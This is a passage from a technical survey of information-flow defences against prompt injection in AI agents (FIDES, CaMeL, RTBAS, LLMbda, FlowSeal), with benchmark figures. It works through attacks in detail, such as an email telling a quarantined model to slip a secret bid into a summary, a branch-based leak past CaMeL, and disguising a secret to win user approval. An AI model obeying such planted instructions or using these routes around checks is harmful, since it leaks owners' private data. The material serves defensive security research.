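The rule for sending email in the FIDES experiments ignored the labels of arguments, so this message would have gone out, although the basic loop would have blocked it.

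A planner cannot follow injected instructions that it never receives, however well the attacker words them. To that extent the guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes that the labels are correct and that the attacker cannot influence anything the planner still sees. The second assumption fails in one of the published examples, where a Slack user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The software hides the channel names and message text, but the planner sees one set of placeholder names per message, so it counts them and adds Alice to the channel with the fewest. Anyone who can post in those channels can change the counts and so influence which channel's messages Alice gets to read, yet FIDES treats the call that adds her as trusted. The forwarding example has a milder form of the problem, since an outsider who sends three emails in a row pushes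 everyone else's out of the batch.

Passing names around is enough only for what Costa and colleagues call *data-independent* tasks. Let T(d) be the set of action sequences, each made up of tool calls and a final reply, that solve a task when the stored data is in state d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d,

so that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails qualifies. Setting up a meeting if one of the emails asks for it does not, because the right calls depend on what the emails say. For such tasks FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but that puts the text into the conversation and raises the context label just as in the basic loop.

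Hiding text from the planner therefore doesn't replace checking its calls. Costa and colleagues attacked three planners, all running on GPT-4o. With the policy checks off, they counted 152 successful injections against the basic loop, 21 against FIDES, whose planner could read the contents of variables, and none against a planner that could only pass variable names. With the checks on, they counted no successful injections against any of the three.

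### A quarantined model

Summarizing an email is harder to secure than forwarding it because a model has to read the text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads that text and only returns a value.

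FIDES offers the quarantined model to its planner as a tool. The planner supplies an instruction and a list of variable names. The software gives the instruction and the hidden contents to a separate model and stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables used. To send the manager a summary of the three emails, the planner makes these calls:

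1. It calls the mail tool and gets three names back.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarise the three hidden emails. The answer goes into a variable labelled (untrusted, secret).
3. It calls the tool that sends messages, with the manager's address and the name of the summary. The call and the address are both (trusted, public).

The supplier's email may well take over the quarantined model in step 2, but the design accounts for this. The model has no tools, so it cannot send anything, and it cannot pass instructions to the planner because the planner never reads its answer. It can still return a bad answer. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. The design therefore deterministically protects the decision to send and the choice of recipient, but the text of the summary depends on how well the quarantined model resists injection.

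CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. Willison gives "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting" as an example of the requests it is meant for. Only the meeting notes record which document Bob wanted. The planner may not read them, but an attacker who can edit them can still name a different document. CaMeL's privileged model therefore writes a whole program from the user's request, in a language resembling Python, before the agent reads any data. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the tool's inputs. The program can use a quarantined model to extract the document's name from the notes, and the name keeps the notes' tags.

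A program can also contain conditions, so its actions can depend on data that the planner has not seen. The interpreter then has to track influence through the conditions as well as through copying, and Garby and colleagues found a case that CaMeL's interpreter misses. It arises in programs of this form:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
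```

The balance is secret. If it is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The next condition then fails, so the assignment to `rich` never runs and `rich` keeps its public label. The last condition therefore appears to depend only on public data, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL does block the direct version, in which the email depends on the balance in a single condition.

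An attacker would still need the planner to write such a program, and the planner writes its first attempt without reading any untrusted text. Later attempts are less well protected, because when a program fails, CaMeL shows the planner an error message that may contain text from the data. CaMeL censors these messages, but without any formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues avoid the problem in their own agent, Randori, by letting the planner test its programs on invented data. In these test runs, reading a file returns a placeholder and making a payment does nothing, so every error message comes from a trusted source. Once a program runs cleanly, the planner writes a final version for the real data. However, the test runs don't reveal violations of the label rules, so these can still stop the final run, when it is too late for the planner to correct them.

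A planner can also give untrusted text control without reading it. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The attacker had edited the file. In two runs, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, the program carried out whatever the file said, and the attack succeeded. In the runs that completed with CaMeL's label checks on, those checks blocked every attack.

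### Finding the text that mattered

Another approach is to leave everything in the conversation and try to work out which parts the next output needs. If the user asked about the supplier's delivery an hour ago and now wants to send the manager a colleague's news, the supplier's email is irrelevant, so there seems little reason for it to taint the call.

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) look for a subset of the inputs that produces a response similar to the one from the full context. They then regenerate the response from that subset and give it only the subset's label. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the amount of computation this requires. A simple search has to try every subset of the inputs. The faster version still tries combinations of label levels, and they estimate that this takes 16 to 64 extra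 model calls for a typical system with four to six levels.

RTBAS replaces the search with a *screener*, which predicts the relevant parts in one go. Each time the agent is about to choose its next tool calls:

1. The screener marks the parts of the conversation that the next output depends on.
2. The software joins the labels of those parts into a label ℓ.
3. The software blanks out every part whose label may not flow to ℓ.
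4. The model chooses its tool calls from what remains, and each call gets the label ℓ.
5. The software compares ℓ with the tool's policy and asks the user if the call does not comply.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the numbered parts of the conversation and lists the relevant ones. The other first has the agent's model draft a response. A small open model then measures how strongly each part of the conversation bears on the draft, and a trained classifier uses these measurements to label each part relevant or not. The classifier was right on 81 per cent of its test data.

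Zhong and colleagues argue that these wrong predictions cannot compromise security. If the screener wrongly leaves out the supplier's email, step 3 removes the email before the model writes anything. The agent may then do its task badly, but it will not follow the supplier's instructions.

The argument holds for instructions and copied text, but not for the screener's own choice, because the screener reads the supplier's email to classify it. If the email causes the screener to classify the next step as depending on the finance director's message and not on the supplier's email, ℓ is (trusted, secret). The model then receives the director's message and writes a call that counts as trusted, although the supplier influenced what the model received. Under a policy that lets trusted calls release secrets, the supplier could cause the director's news to be released. This follows from the algorithm,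 but Zhong and colleagues did not test such an attack. The damage is limited because, with four labels, the attacker can only choose among four versions of the conversation. A tool policy that also restricts secret data would send the call to the user for approval. Even so, the robustness of a release depends partly on a model's judgement of the attacker's text, which is not true of hidden variables.

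Narrowing also cannot help when the action really does depend on untrusted text. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, a kind of cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the web page, so a correct screener includes the page and the agent must ask the user.

*GIF* (2026) measures a passage's influence instead of predicting it, by slightly changing the model's internal representation of the passage and observing how far the output probabilities shift. If they barely shift, the passage counts as carrying little information. The result is a number, so someone still has to decide how much influence is too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem.

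### Forking and clearing a conversation

FIDES and CaMeL both build the split between two models into their architecture. In LLMbda, the programming language by Garby and colleagues, a programmer can express it in a few lines. The language treats the conversation with the model as a piece of state with its own label, and it has three relevant operations:

- `@p` adds the prompt p to the conversation and returns the model's reply.
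- `fork e` saves the conversation, runs the expression e, and then restores the saved conversation. Only the value of e survives.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A quarantined model is then an ordinary function:

```
quarantine = \prompt.
  let pair = fork (let _ = clear in @prompt) in
  pair.[1]
```

The backslash introduces the function's argument. The reply arrives as a pair, a flag for success and the value itself, and the last line takes the value. Suppose the main conversation has the label (trusted, public) and the prompt contains the supplier's email:

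1. `fork` saves the main conversation.
2. `clear` empties the working copy, whose label falls to that of the current program point.
3. `@prompt` adds the email. The copy becomes (untrusted, public), and so does the reply.
4. `fork` throws the copy away and restores the main conversation, which is still (trusted, public). The reply comes back as an untrusted value.

Both operations are necessary. Without `fork`, the supplier's email would stay in the main conversation. Without `clear`, the model would read the email alongside everything the user had said so far, and the reply would inherit the label of all of it.

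The function contains no special security rule because its safety comes from the labels that the language tracks in every program. If a programmer left out `fork`, the conversation would become untrusted and calls would be blocked, so data would not leak silently. The labels also give protection if the quarantined model returns code instead of a summary. LLMbda can run that code, but it runs at a program point with the reply's label, so a tool that requires trusted input rejects its calls. LLMbda also prevents CaMeL's leak through the untaken branch, by stopping the run if a program tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem covers all these cases, assuming the programmer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks in the tools.

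### A trusted call with corrupted content

These designs protect the call and the recipient but not the content, so an attacker who controls only the content can still get a secret out.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the information about delivery dates in the three most recent emails and send the summary to the project's mailing list, which includes the supplier. One email is from the finance director to the user alone, about the bid of 40 million euros. In another, a colleague tells the whole list that assembly starts on Monday. In the third, the supplier tells the whole list that the parts will arrive on Thursday, and adds an instruction for any model that reads the email to put the figure from the finance director's email at the end of the summary.

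The planner sees three names. It asks the quarantined model for a summary of delivery dates, and the quarantined model, with all three emails in front of it, obeys the supplier. The planner then sends the result to the list. At no point has it read the supplier's text, and it makes exactly the calls it would have made anyway. With a second mailbox in which the bid is 55 million, the list receives the following:

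| Director's email | Harmless supplier email | Injected supplier email |
|---|---|---|
| Bid of 40 million | "Parts Thursday, assembly Monday" | "Parts Thursday, assembly Monday. 40 million" |
| Bid of 55 million | "Parts Thursday, assembly Monday" | "Parts Thursday, assembly Monday. 55 million" |

The supplier can tell the runs apart only when they contain its injection, so the release is not robust. The supplier has used a legitimate release to extract a secret.

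The email policy in the FIDES experiments would permit this. The reader check fails because the supplier isn't allowed to read the director's message, but the policy accepts a trusted call even so, which is the same gap as in the 2003 typing rule.

Costa and colleagues know that injections can corrupt text in this way. They didn't count such attacks as successful injections, reasoning that they neither change the planner's course nor violate confidentiality. That reasoning holds for the attack they describe, in which a planted sentence makes the agent recommend a particular hotel, but not when the quarantined model reads untrusted text and a secret together. The case above is a deduction from their published policies, and their experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

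### Checking the content as well

The remedy corresponds to the 2006 typing rule, which also requires the declassified data to be trusted. *SPA* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before running it, computes a single label for each step s that uses the variables x₁ to xₙ:

λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

Here pc is the label of the program point and λ(x) is the label of the variable x. A tool that requires trusted input then rejects a corrupted summary even if the decision to send it was trusted. SPA applies the same check to anything it displays to the user. EchoLeak got data out through displayed output.

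*SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that operate a web browser, adds a fallback for untrusted calls, which may send information only to people or sites already entitled to read it. Trusted calls may send it anywhere. A call counts as trusted only if neither the context nor the tool's input contains untrusted data, including data inside variables.

The table compares these rules on four summaries for the mailing list, assuming that the planner never reads the emails and the call is therefore always trusted.

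| Rule | Corrupted summary of all three emails | Honest summary of all three | Summary of the director's and colleague's emails | Summary of the colleague's and supplier's emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call trusted, or readers entitled (FIDES, for email) | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| Call and content trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Sent | Blocked |
| Readers entitled | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Sent |
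| Call and content trusted, or readers entitled (SPIDES) | Blocked | Blocked | Sent | Sent |
| Call trusted, and readers entitled | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Sent |

Every rule that blocks the corrupted summary also blocks the uncorrupted one, because their labels are the same. A rule that allows a release only when the content is trusted would block even the forwarding of three emails unchanged, where no model touches the text. The SPIDES rule blocks the fewest legitimate releases, but it still forbids the summary for the manager whenever an outsider wrote one of the emails and the manager has not received them all.

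*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tries to tell the two summaries apart by their content. Before a release, a separate model call receives the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if it is unrelated to all of the records. That would probably catch "40 million" at the end of a note about deliveries. But the attacker may have shaped some of the text in the proposed output, so the checking model can be attacked too, and it might miss a disguised figure. The rule would also block a summary of the director's message that the user wanted to send.

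A tool that checks the content but not the recipient has the opposite gap. An example tool in LLMbda sends an email only if the subject and body are trusted, but accepts any address. Garby and colleagues use it to send a meeting reminder to an address that a quarantined model found in an untrusted email. They point out that nothing guarantees the address. The reminder contains no secrets, but the tool would also send a trusted body that is secret, such as the quarterly figures, to whatever address was in the untrusted email. The payment tool in their banking agent is stricter. It requires the recipient to be trusted and also entitled to read the amount, the subject and the date.

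Processing the emails separately is better than blocking the mailing-list summary. Willison describes a pattern where a separate sub-agent reads each file in a folder and answers only whether it is one of this month's invoices. The agent then sends the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect the answers about the other files. LLMbda separates items by using one `fork` for each. Garby and colleagues use this to extract postcodes from three addresses, with shared instructions and a fresh copy of the conversation for each address.

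If the agent summarised each email in its own quarantined call, the supplier's instruction would never reach the model that reads the director's message. The summary of the director's email would be trusted, and the summary of the supplier's would contain only what the supplier wrote to the list anyway. Sending the two summaries side by side is robust, since the supplier's text cannot change what the list learns about the bid. The software would have to check them separately, because the join of their labels is untrusted and secret, like the label on the original summary. The method fails when a model has to read both emails together, for example to check whether the supplier's delivery date fits a deadline in the director's message.

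## Allowing untrusted text a limited influence on release

Some jobs require an agent to let an outsider's text affect what it releases. Suppose a company sets up an agent to answer suppliers who email to ask whether the company has paid an invoice. The payment records are private, and the supplier's email determines whether the agent discloses an entry and which one. Robust declassification forbids this, even though the company intends it, because a supplier who asks about invoice 118 learns something that a supplier who asks nothing does not.

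### A buyer who chooses the secret

Myers and colleagues discuss the same problem in a program that sells information:

```
[•];
if x = 1 then z := declassify(y1)
else z := declassify(y2)
```

The secrets y1 and y2 are both for sale, and the buyer chooses one by setting x in the hole. The seller accepts either choice as long as the buyer pays. If two memories differ only in y1, a buyer who sets x to 1 can tell them apart, but a buyer who sets x to 2 receives the same y2 from both and cannot. The program is therefore not robust, although one can reasonably call it secure.

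The proposed remedy is an operation called `endorse`, which returns a value unchanged but raises its integrity label. The programmer endorses x and branches on the endorsed copy, thereby declaring that the seller's policy does not depend on the value of x.

*Qualified robustness* is robust declassification with one change. Wherever the program endorses a value, the definition supposes that the result could be anything. A program started from a given memory then has a set of possible outcomes, and two such sets look alike if every outcome in each has a match in the other. The condition keeps the form it had for robust declassification, but its premise and its conclusion now compare sets of outcomes. Suppose that y2 is 9 and that the program also holds a third secret, w, which is not for sale:

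| How the memories differ | Possible z from M₁ | Possible z from M₂ | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 is 5 or 6 | 5 or 9 | 6 or 9 | Nothing, because the premise is false |
| w is 2 or 3 (y1 is 5 in both) | 5 or 9 | 5 or 9 | No attack may reveal the difference |

The buyer can choose between the two releases that the program offers but cannot use the choice to obtain w.

### Endorsing at a trusted point

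An attacker who controls whether an endorsement happens can use it to cause a release. Myers and colleagues give this example, in which x and z are untrusted, y is trusted and initially false, and w is secret:

```
[•];
if x then y := endorse(z)
else skip;
if y then v := declassify(w)
else skip
```

If the attacker makes x false, y stays false and the program releases nothing. If the attacker makes x true, y may become true and the program may publish w. The program violates qualified robustness even though it endorses z openly.

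The typing rule for v := endorse(e, ℓ) requires that e be untrusted, that ℓ be trusted and have the same confidentiality as e, and that

ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ the label of v.

A trusted variable can therefore receive an endorsed value only at a trusted program point. The rule rejects the example because the endorsement depends on x. Myers and colleagues prove that every program that passes the extended rules satisfies qualified robustness, provided the attacker's code contains no `endorse`.

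The definition is sometimes too lenient because it counts releases that can never happen. In one example program, an untrusted number is reduced to 0 or 1 and then endorsed, and the program publishes a secret if the result is above 42. The result can never be above 42, but the definition treats this release as possible, so the secret counts as one the program may release anyway. The definition therefore allows a later line that lets the attacker publish the same secret at will. The typing rules still reject the program, because the later line depends on an untrusted variable.

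LLMbda, the programming language for agents, applies the same restriction while a program runs. The integrity label of an endorsed value is the join of the label the programmer requested and the label of the program point. So inside a branch that depends on an untrusted email, `endorse` returns a value that is still untrusted, and endorsements in code that comes from an injected email have no effect.

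Garby and colleagues point out a way around this protection. If a program endorses the email and then builds code from it, the code runs at a trusted point and can endorse any value. They suggest a stricter version of `endorse` that marks each value it endorses and rejects any value already marked. Code from a model may not contain the original, unrestricted operation.

### Answers from a short list

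The most cautious approach is to endorse only answers from a short, fixed list. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that acknowledges incoming emails and puts a category, such as "general", in the subject line of each reply. The category is untrusted because a quarantined model derives it from the email, but the tool that sends email requires a trusted subject. If the program endorses only categories on its list, an outsider can influence which category an email receives but cannot write the subject line.

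It would be natural to check the answer first and endorse it if it passes. But the check reads the untrusted answer, so whatever depends on the check happens at an untrusted point, where `endorse` does nothing. Garby and colleagues therefore endorse first and check the endorsed copy:

```
let w = endorse [] v in
if any (\x. x == w) dom then w else v
```

Here `v` is the model's answer, `[]` specifies a trusted label, and `dom` is the list. If the answer is on the list, the program returns a trusted copy. Otherwise it returns the original, which any tool that requires trusted input rejects. The programmer has to fix the list in advance, because an attacker who could add to it could get any text endorsed.

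In FIDES, the software that runs the quarantined model uses constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only text that fits a set format, such as yes or no. An injected instruction can then change a no to a yes but cannot produce a sentence. Costa and colleagues record the answer's type in its label so that a policy can make an exception for a yes or no, though their experiments did not use this exception. Garby and colleagues object that when such a value passes, nobody can tell from the run whether the designer intended to release it or whether it is a leak of the same type. An explicit `endorse` at least gives a reviewer a line of code to examine.

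*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets restricted answers reach the planner itself. Its quarantined agent may pass on integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote, but no free text. One of the test applications shops online and considers product reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined agent reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

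Injection attacks failed in all three applications that Jacob and colleagues built. The reviews still influence the purchase, as intended, and someone who writes most of them can move the medians anywhere on the scale. Jacob and colleagues assume that attackers have not injected instructions into most of a product's reviews.

### Checked values and one-time approvals

Many tasks need a value that nobody can list in advance, such as the name of a file. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has trusted code endorse such values. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test to find out which file to repair, and an attacker may have influenced the log. The model proposes a file path, which stays untrusted. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form, checks it against the repository and the policy, and issues a *typed release*, which makes the path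 acceptable for one particular argument of a tool call.

The typed release for the path does not allow text in the log to determine which tool runs, mark the change as approved or trigger a second attempt. Each of those needs its own authorisation, and the software checks all the authorisations against one record of the proposed action just before the tool runs. The agent may still quote the log in a comment, as text with no authority. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action get past this check, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. An attacker can still steer the agent to the wrong file if the policy permits that file.

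Checking some values gives very little protection. If the user asks Garby and colleagues' banking agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent has to endorse the account number it finds there. Almost any number is plausible, so whoever can edit the file can choose who gets the money. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that none of their restrictions justifies this endorsement. They justify it by the user's decision to have that particular bill paid.

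A person can also approve each release. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that sends sensitive data to certain recipients only with a human's one-time approval. Each approval covers a single message, identified by a digest (a short code computed from the message's content), and specifies the recipient, the versions of the sources behind the message, their labels and a deadline. If an injection makes the agent alter the text or the address after the person has approved, the approval no longer matches and the software does not send the message. Sending the message uses up the approval, as does an attempt whose outcome the software cannot determine, because the message may already have gone.

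Zhang's release declassifies one message without changing any labels, so the source data needs a new release next time. It also does not endorse anything. An operation can have a minimum integrity requirement that blocks untrusted text even if the person approves the release. Without one, the person may be approving text that a stranger has shaped, and safety depends on how carefully they read it. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on confirmations can tire users and expose them to social engineering.

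### How much influence a choice carries

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. When a program endorses several independent choices, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up, so k choices among n options carry at most

log₂ nᵏ = k log₂ n bits.

| What the agent endorses | Maximum influence |
|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 bit |
| One category out of 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One whole number from 1 to 100 | 6.6 bits |
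| A category out of 5 for each of 20 emails | 46.4 bits |
| One whole number of up to 300 digits | 997 bits |
| Text of any length | No limit |

Requiring untrusted text to be converted to an integer does not by itself limit its influence, because a 997-bit integer can encode about 120 characters of text. Jacob and colleagues argue that integers are safe because they cannot contain a command. A planner would have to decode the integer before it could obey a command encoded in it, which seems unlikely, but the developer can avoid relying on this by allowing only numbers from 1 to 5.

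Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal version of this limit for their construct. The limit also applies only to a fixed number of choices, and an outsider who can send another email gets another choice, so a designer who wants to cap an outsider's total influence has to count endorsements across conversations.

### One bit can release a whole document

The number of bits measures how far an outsider can steer an agent, which may differ greatly from how much the outsider learns. Myers and colleagues use the example of Battleship, in which each player hides ships on a grid and the opponent names squares to learn whether they contain a ship. The program endorses the opponent's move and then declassifies the answer for that square. On the usual grid of 100 squares, a move carries 6.6 bits of influence but reveals at most 1 bit about the ships. An opponent who can keep playing eventually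 learns where every ship is.

The leak can also be much larger than the influence. Suppose the user tells the email agent to send the finance director's message to the supplier once the supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement. A quarantined model reads the supplier's latest email and answers yes or no, and the program endorses the answer. The supplier has signed nothing but can write otherwise:

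| Director's message | Supplier writes that they have not signed | Supplier writes that they have signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bid of 40 million | Nothing | The whole message, giving 40 million |
| Bid of 55 million | Nothing | The whole message, giving 55 million |

If the message has 2,000 characters of 8 bits each, one untrusted bit has released 16,000 bits of private text. The supplier only had to make a false statement, not inject a command. Qualified robustness permits this because the programmer, by endorsing the answer, declared either value acceptable.

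Limiting the influence of untrusted text is still useful because it limits the number of cases a reviewer has to consider. For a single yes or no, the reviewer can ask whether the company would be content to send the message on the supplier's word alone. Twenty independent yes-or-no answers give 1,048,576 combinations, too many to review one by one. In this example, it is better to look for the signature in the company's own records, which the supplier cannot change, so that no endorsement is needed.

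### Endorsing only what its author could read

Endorsement can also go wrong when the endorsed data contains a secret. Cecchetti and colleagues show this with a flawed password checker, simplified here:

```
check_password(guess):
  endorsed_guess := endorse(guess)
  result := (endorsed_guess = password)
  return declassify(result)
```

The programmer has labelled the guess secret as well as untrusted. Because the password is secret too, the label rules allow faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program to pass the password itself as the guess. The comparison then succeeds, and an attacker who does not know the password can log in. The program passes all the earlier rules, because the endorsement happens at a trusted point and the declassified result is trusted, but it wrongly endorses secret data as if the attacker had typed it.

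*Transparent endorsement* forbids this by allowing a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. Users can read what they type, so the label of the guess should mark it as readable by the user who typed it. The password can then no longer flow into the guess, because the attacker is not allowed to read the password.

Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can beat Alice without ever seeing her bid:

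1. Alice sends her bid to the auctioneer under a label that lets neither bidder open it without the other's agreement.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice cannot change it on her own, and passes it on to both bidders still sealed.
3. Bob sets his own bid to Alice's bid plus one. The result has the same confidentiality label as Alice's bid, so the rules allow the calculation.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and then opens both.

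Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin. The declassification breaks no rule, because both bids are trusted by the time the auctioneer opens them. The auctioneer errs earlier, by endorsing a bid that Bob could not have read. If each bid has a label that lets only its bidder read it, the rules no longer let Alice's bid flow into Bob's.

*Mauling* means changing data in a way that depends on secrets one cannot read. Kanniwadi and Myers give the example of a Unix program that can blank out the first page of a file it has permission to write but not read. Some encryption schemes also let an attacker alter a message predictably without decrypting it.

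Cecchetti and colleagues combine robust declassification with transparent endorsement in a property called *nonmalleable information flow*. Kanniwadi and Myers define it by simulation, as they do robust declassification. The properties differ only in the powers of the weaker attacker who has to imitate the real one:

| Property | What the weaker attacker may change | May the weaker attacker read public data? |
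|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing | No |
| Robust declassification | Nothing | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Untrusted data, but only to values they supply explicitly | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Untrusted data, but only to values they supply explicitly | Yes |

The auction fails because no attacker who has to name a figure can always bid exactly one more than Alice.

With a single attacker, the four labels form a diamond. The combined rules let declassification move data from (trusted, secret) to (trusted, public), and let endorsement move data from (untrusted, public) to (trusted, public). Neither may move data out of (untrusted, secret), so once the attacker's text has influenced data that contains a secret, no permitted step can release that data.

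### When a user approves a hidden secret

The same problem can arise when an agent asks its user for approval. In the earlier mailing-list example, an injection in the supplier's email made a quarantined model add the finance director's bid to a summary of three emails, and the summary went to a list that included the supplier. Suppose the software asks the user before sending the summary, and the injection disguises the bid as a delivery reference. The user sees "Parts Thursday, assembly Monday. Ref. 0040", finds the dates correct and approves.

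Without an integrity requirement, a one-time release like Zhang's would not prevent this, because the user has seen the exact text and recipients. The user did not know that the reference number came from the director's message, and by approving the release, vouched for text that the supplier had influenced but was not allowed to read.

Transparent endorsement would make the software reject this approval, because the summary's label is (untrusted, secret). It would also make the software reject approval of an honest summary of the same three emails. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams requires the user's approval in this situation, so it relies on the user to notice anything odd. LLMbda does not enforce transparency either, since its `endorse` accepts secret data and leaves it secret.

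The software could instead prepare a separate summary of each email, as the previous section described, and ask the user about each one. The user may endorse the summary of the supplier's email, because the supplier could have read everything in it. The user may also declassify the summary of the director's email, because the supplier had no influence on it. If the bid appears in the director's summary, the user at least knows where it came from.

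The supplier in this attack only writes a fixed email, and the model turns the bid into a reference number. Under a literal reading of Kanniwadi and Myers's definition, this supplier is therefore an attacker who does not maul. The definition rules out the attack only if one treats whatever an injected model writes as the attacker's own work. The rule about labels does not depend on that interpretation.

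### Outsiders who simply ask

An outsider may obtain private data without injecting a command. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) concerns assistants that legitimately hold someone's private records and handle requests from other people. It presents three attacks that consist of ordinary requests. Broadly, they make a disclosure look like routine work or cause it indirectly, so the agent does not detect a request for private information.

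One of the defences tested was a prompt that told the agent to check who was asking, obtain consent from the person concerned and only then answer. Two older attacks extracted 1.9 and 3.0 per cent of the private items, while the new ones extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent. The agent began these steps only when it recognised a message as a request for information, and the attackers controlled how the message looked.

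The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, moves the decision to check out of the model's hands:

1. The software labels private records using information about who owns them, such as the sender of an email or the access list of a document.
2. It keeps track of which records the agent has read.
3. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. It lets the call through if the owner trusts the recipient and refuses it if the owner has blocked the recipient.
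4. For any other recipient, a separate model call compares the proposed text with the records and approves it only if the two are unrelated.

| Type of attack | Private items leaked with the prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure presented as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by indirect signals | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure on different channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

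The agent in these tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is no longer a leading model. With two other models, the first type of attack still leaked under 2 per cent of the items through FlowSeal. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 per cent under the prompt.

FIDES would treat the outsider's message as untrusted text, whether or not it contained a command, and would block the agent from sending the records without having to judge whether the request was suspicious. But once the agent had read the records, FIDES would also block a harmless reply to the outsider. FlowSeal's model check is meant to let harmless replies through. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. A rule that allowed everything let the first type of attack leak 24.9 per cent of the items.

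Whether FlowSeal's releases are robust depends on this check. An outsider cannot stop it from running, because code outside the model controls whether it runs. If the check never made a mistake, approved text would contain nothing from the records, so there would be no release of secrets for an outsider to influence. The paper's theorem has the same condition: no private record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the check wrongly approves it.

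In practice the requester helps shape the text. The researchers report that paraphrased values can escape the check, and they expect that a fact spread over several messages might too. A requester who finds wording that the check misses can learn things that someone making a plain request would not, which robust declassification forbids. The check's refusals may also reveal something, since they depend on what the records contain.

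FlowSeal is therefore not strictly robust, although it makes extraction much harder. A requester who studies the check may succeed more often than the measured rates indicate, because the researchers designed their three attacks against defences that rely on the agent's own judgement. They also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so the results do not show how well the check would work against text written to mislead it.

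FlowSeal has another way to release data, which comes closer to qualified robustness. The agent can ask the owner to release particular records to a particular recipient, and if the owner agrees, the software supplies the text of the message. The requester still influences which records the agent asks about. But the owner decides whether to release them, and the requester has much less opportunity to shape the message.

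## What enforcement costs

Label checks prevent leaks by refusing tool calls, including some the user wanted. An agent can recover many of these calls by asking the user for approval, but that takes up the user's attention. The checks also require somebody to label the data. Researchers have measured the tasks that fail because of refused calls far more thoroughly than the approvals or the labelling work. Most of their figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a travel-booking service, a bank account, a team on Slack, and an office with email, calendar and files.

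### AgentDojo and its labels

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. The user tasks are ordinary requests, such as reserving a hotel if its rating is above 4, and the injection tasks are an attacker's goals, such as getting the agent to send money. To measure utility, the researchers counted how many user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. To measure security, they paired each user task with every injection task from the same environment and planted the attacker's text in data the agent would read. The text named the tools the agent should call, a method that had worked better than others against GPT-4o.

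AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task attacks it. If one attack uses the body of an email, every email body is untrusted, whoever sent it. This restricts legitimate work, but it gives the defence a complete list of the places where an attack can appear, which no real deployment has. They also chose a policy for each of 27 tools, 22 of which run only in a trusted context, including the tools for payments and bookings.

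The results with GPT-4o are below. Completed tasks are averages over the four environments.

| Planner | Injections, checks off | Injections, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variable names only | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The injection counts are the researchers' own. AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave slightly higher counts, such as 160 for the basic loop and 3 for FIDES with checks. It counted some attacks as successful even though the policy blocked the tool call, and it also counted some that did things the policy allows, such as adding a calendar event with no participants.

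The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the policies forbid the calls these attacks need. The results don't cover attacks that corrupt the content of a permitted call, as in the mailing-list example.

Some of the completed tasks also make the planner look more capable than it is. A planner that sees only variable names should fail whenever a task requires reading untrusted text, but it sometimes passed by guessing. In one travel task, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

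### Hiding text and refusing calls

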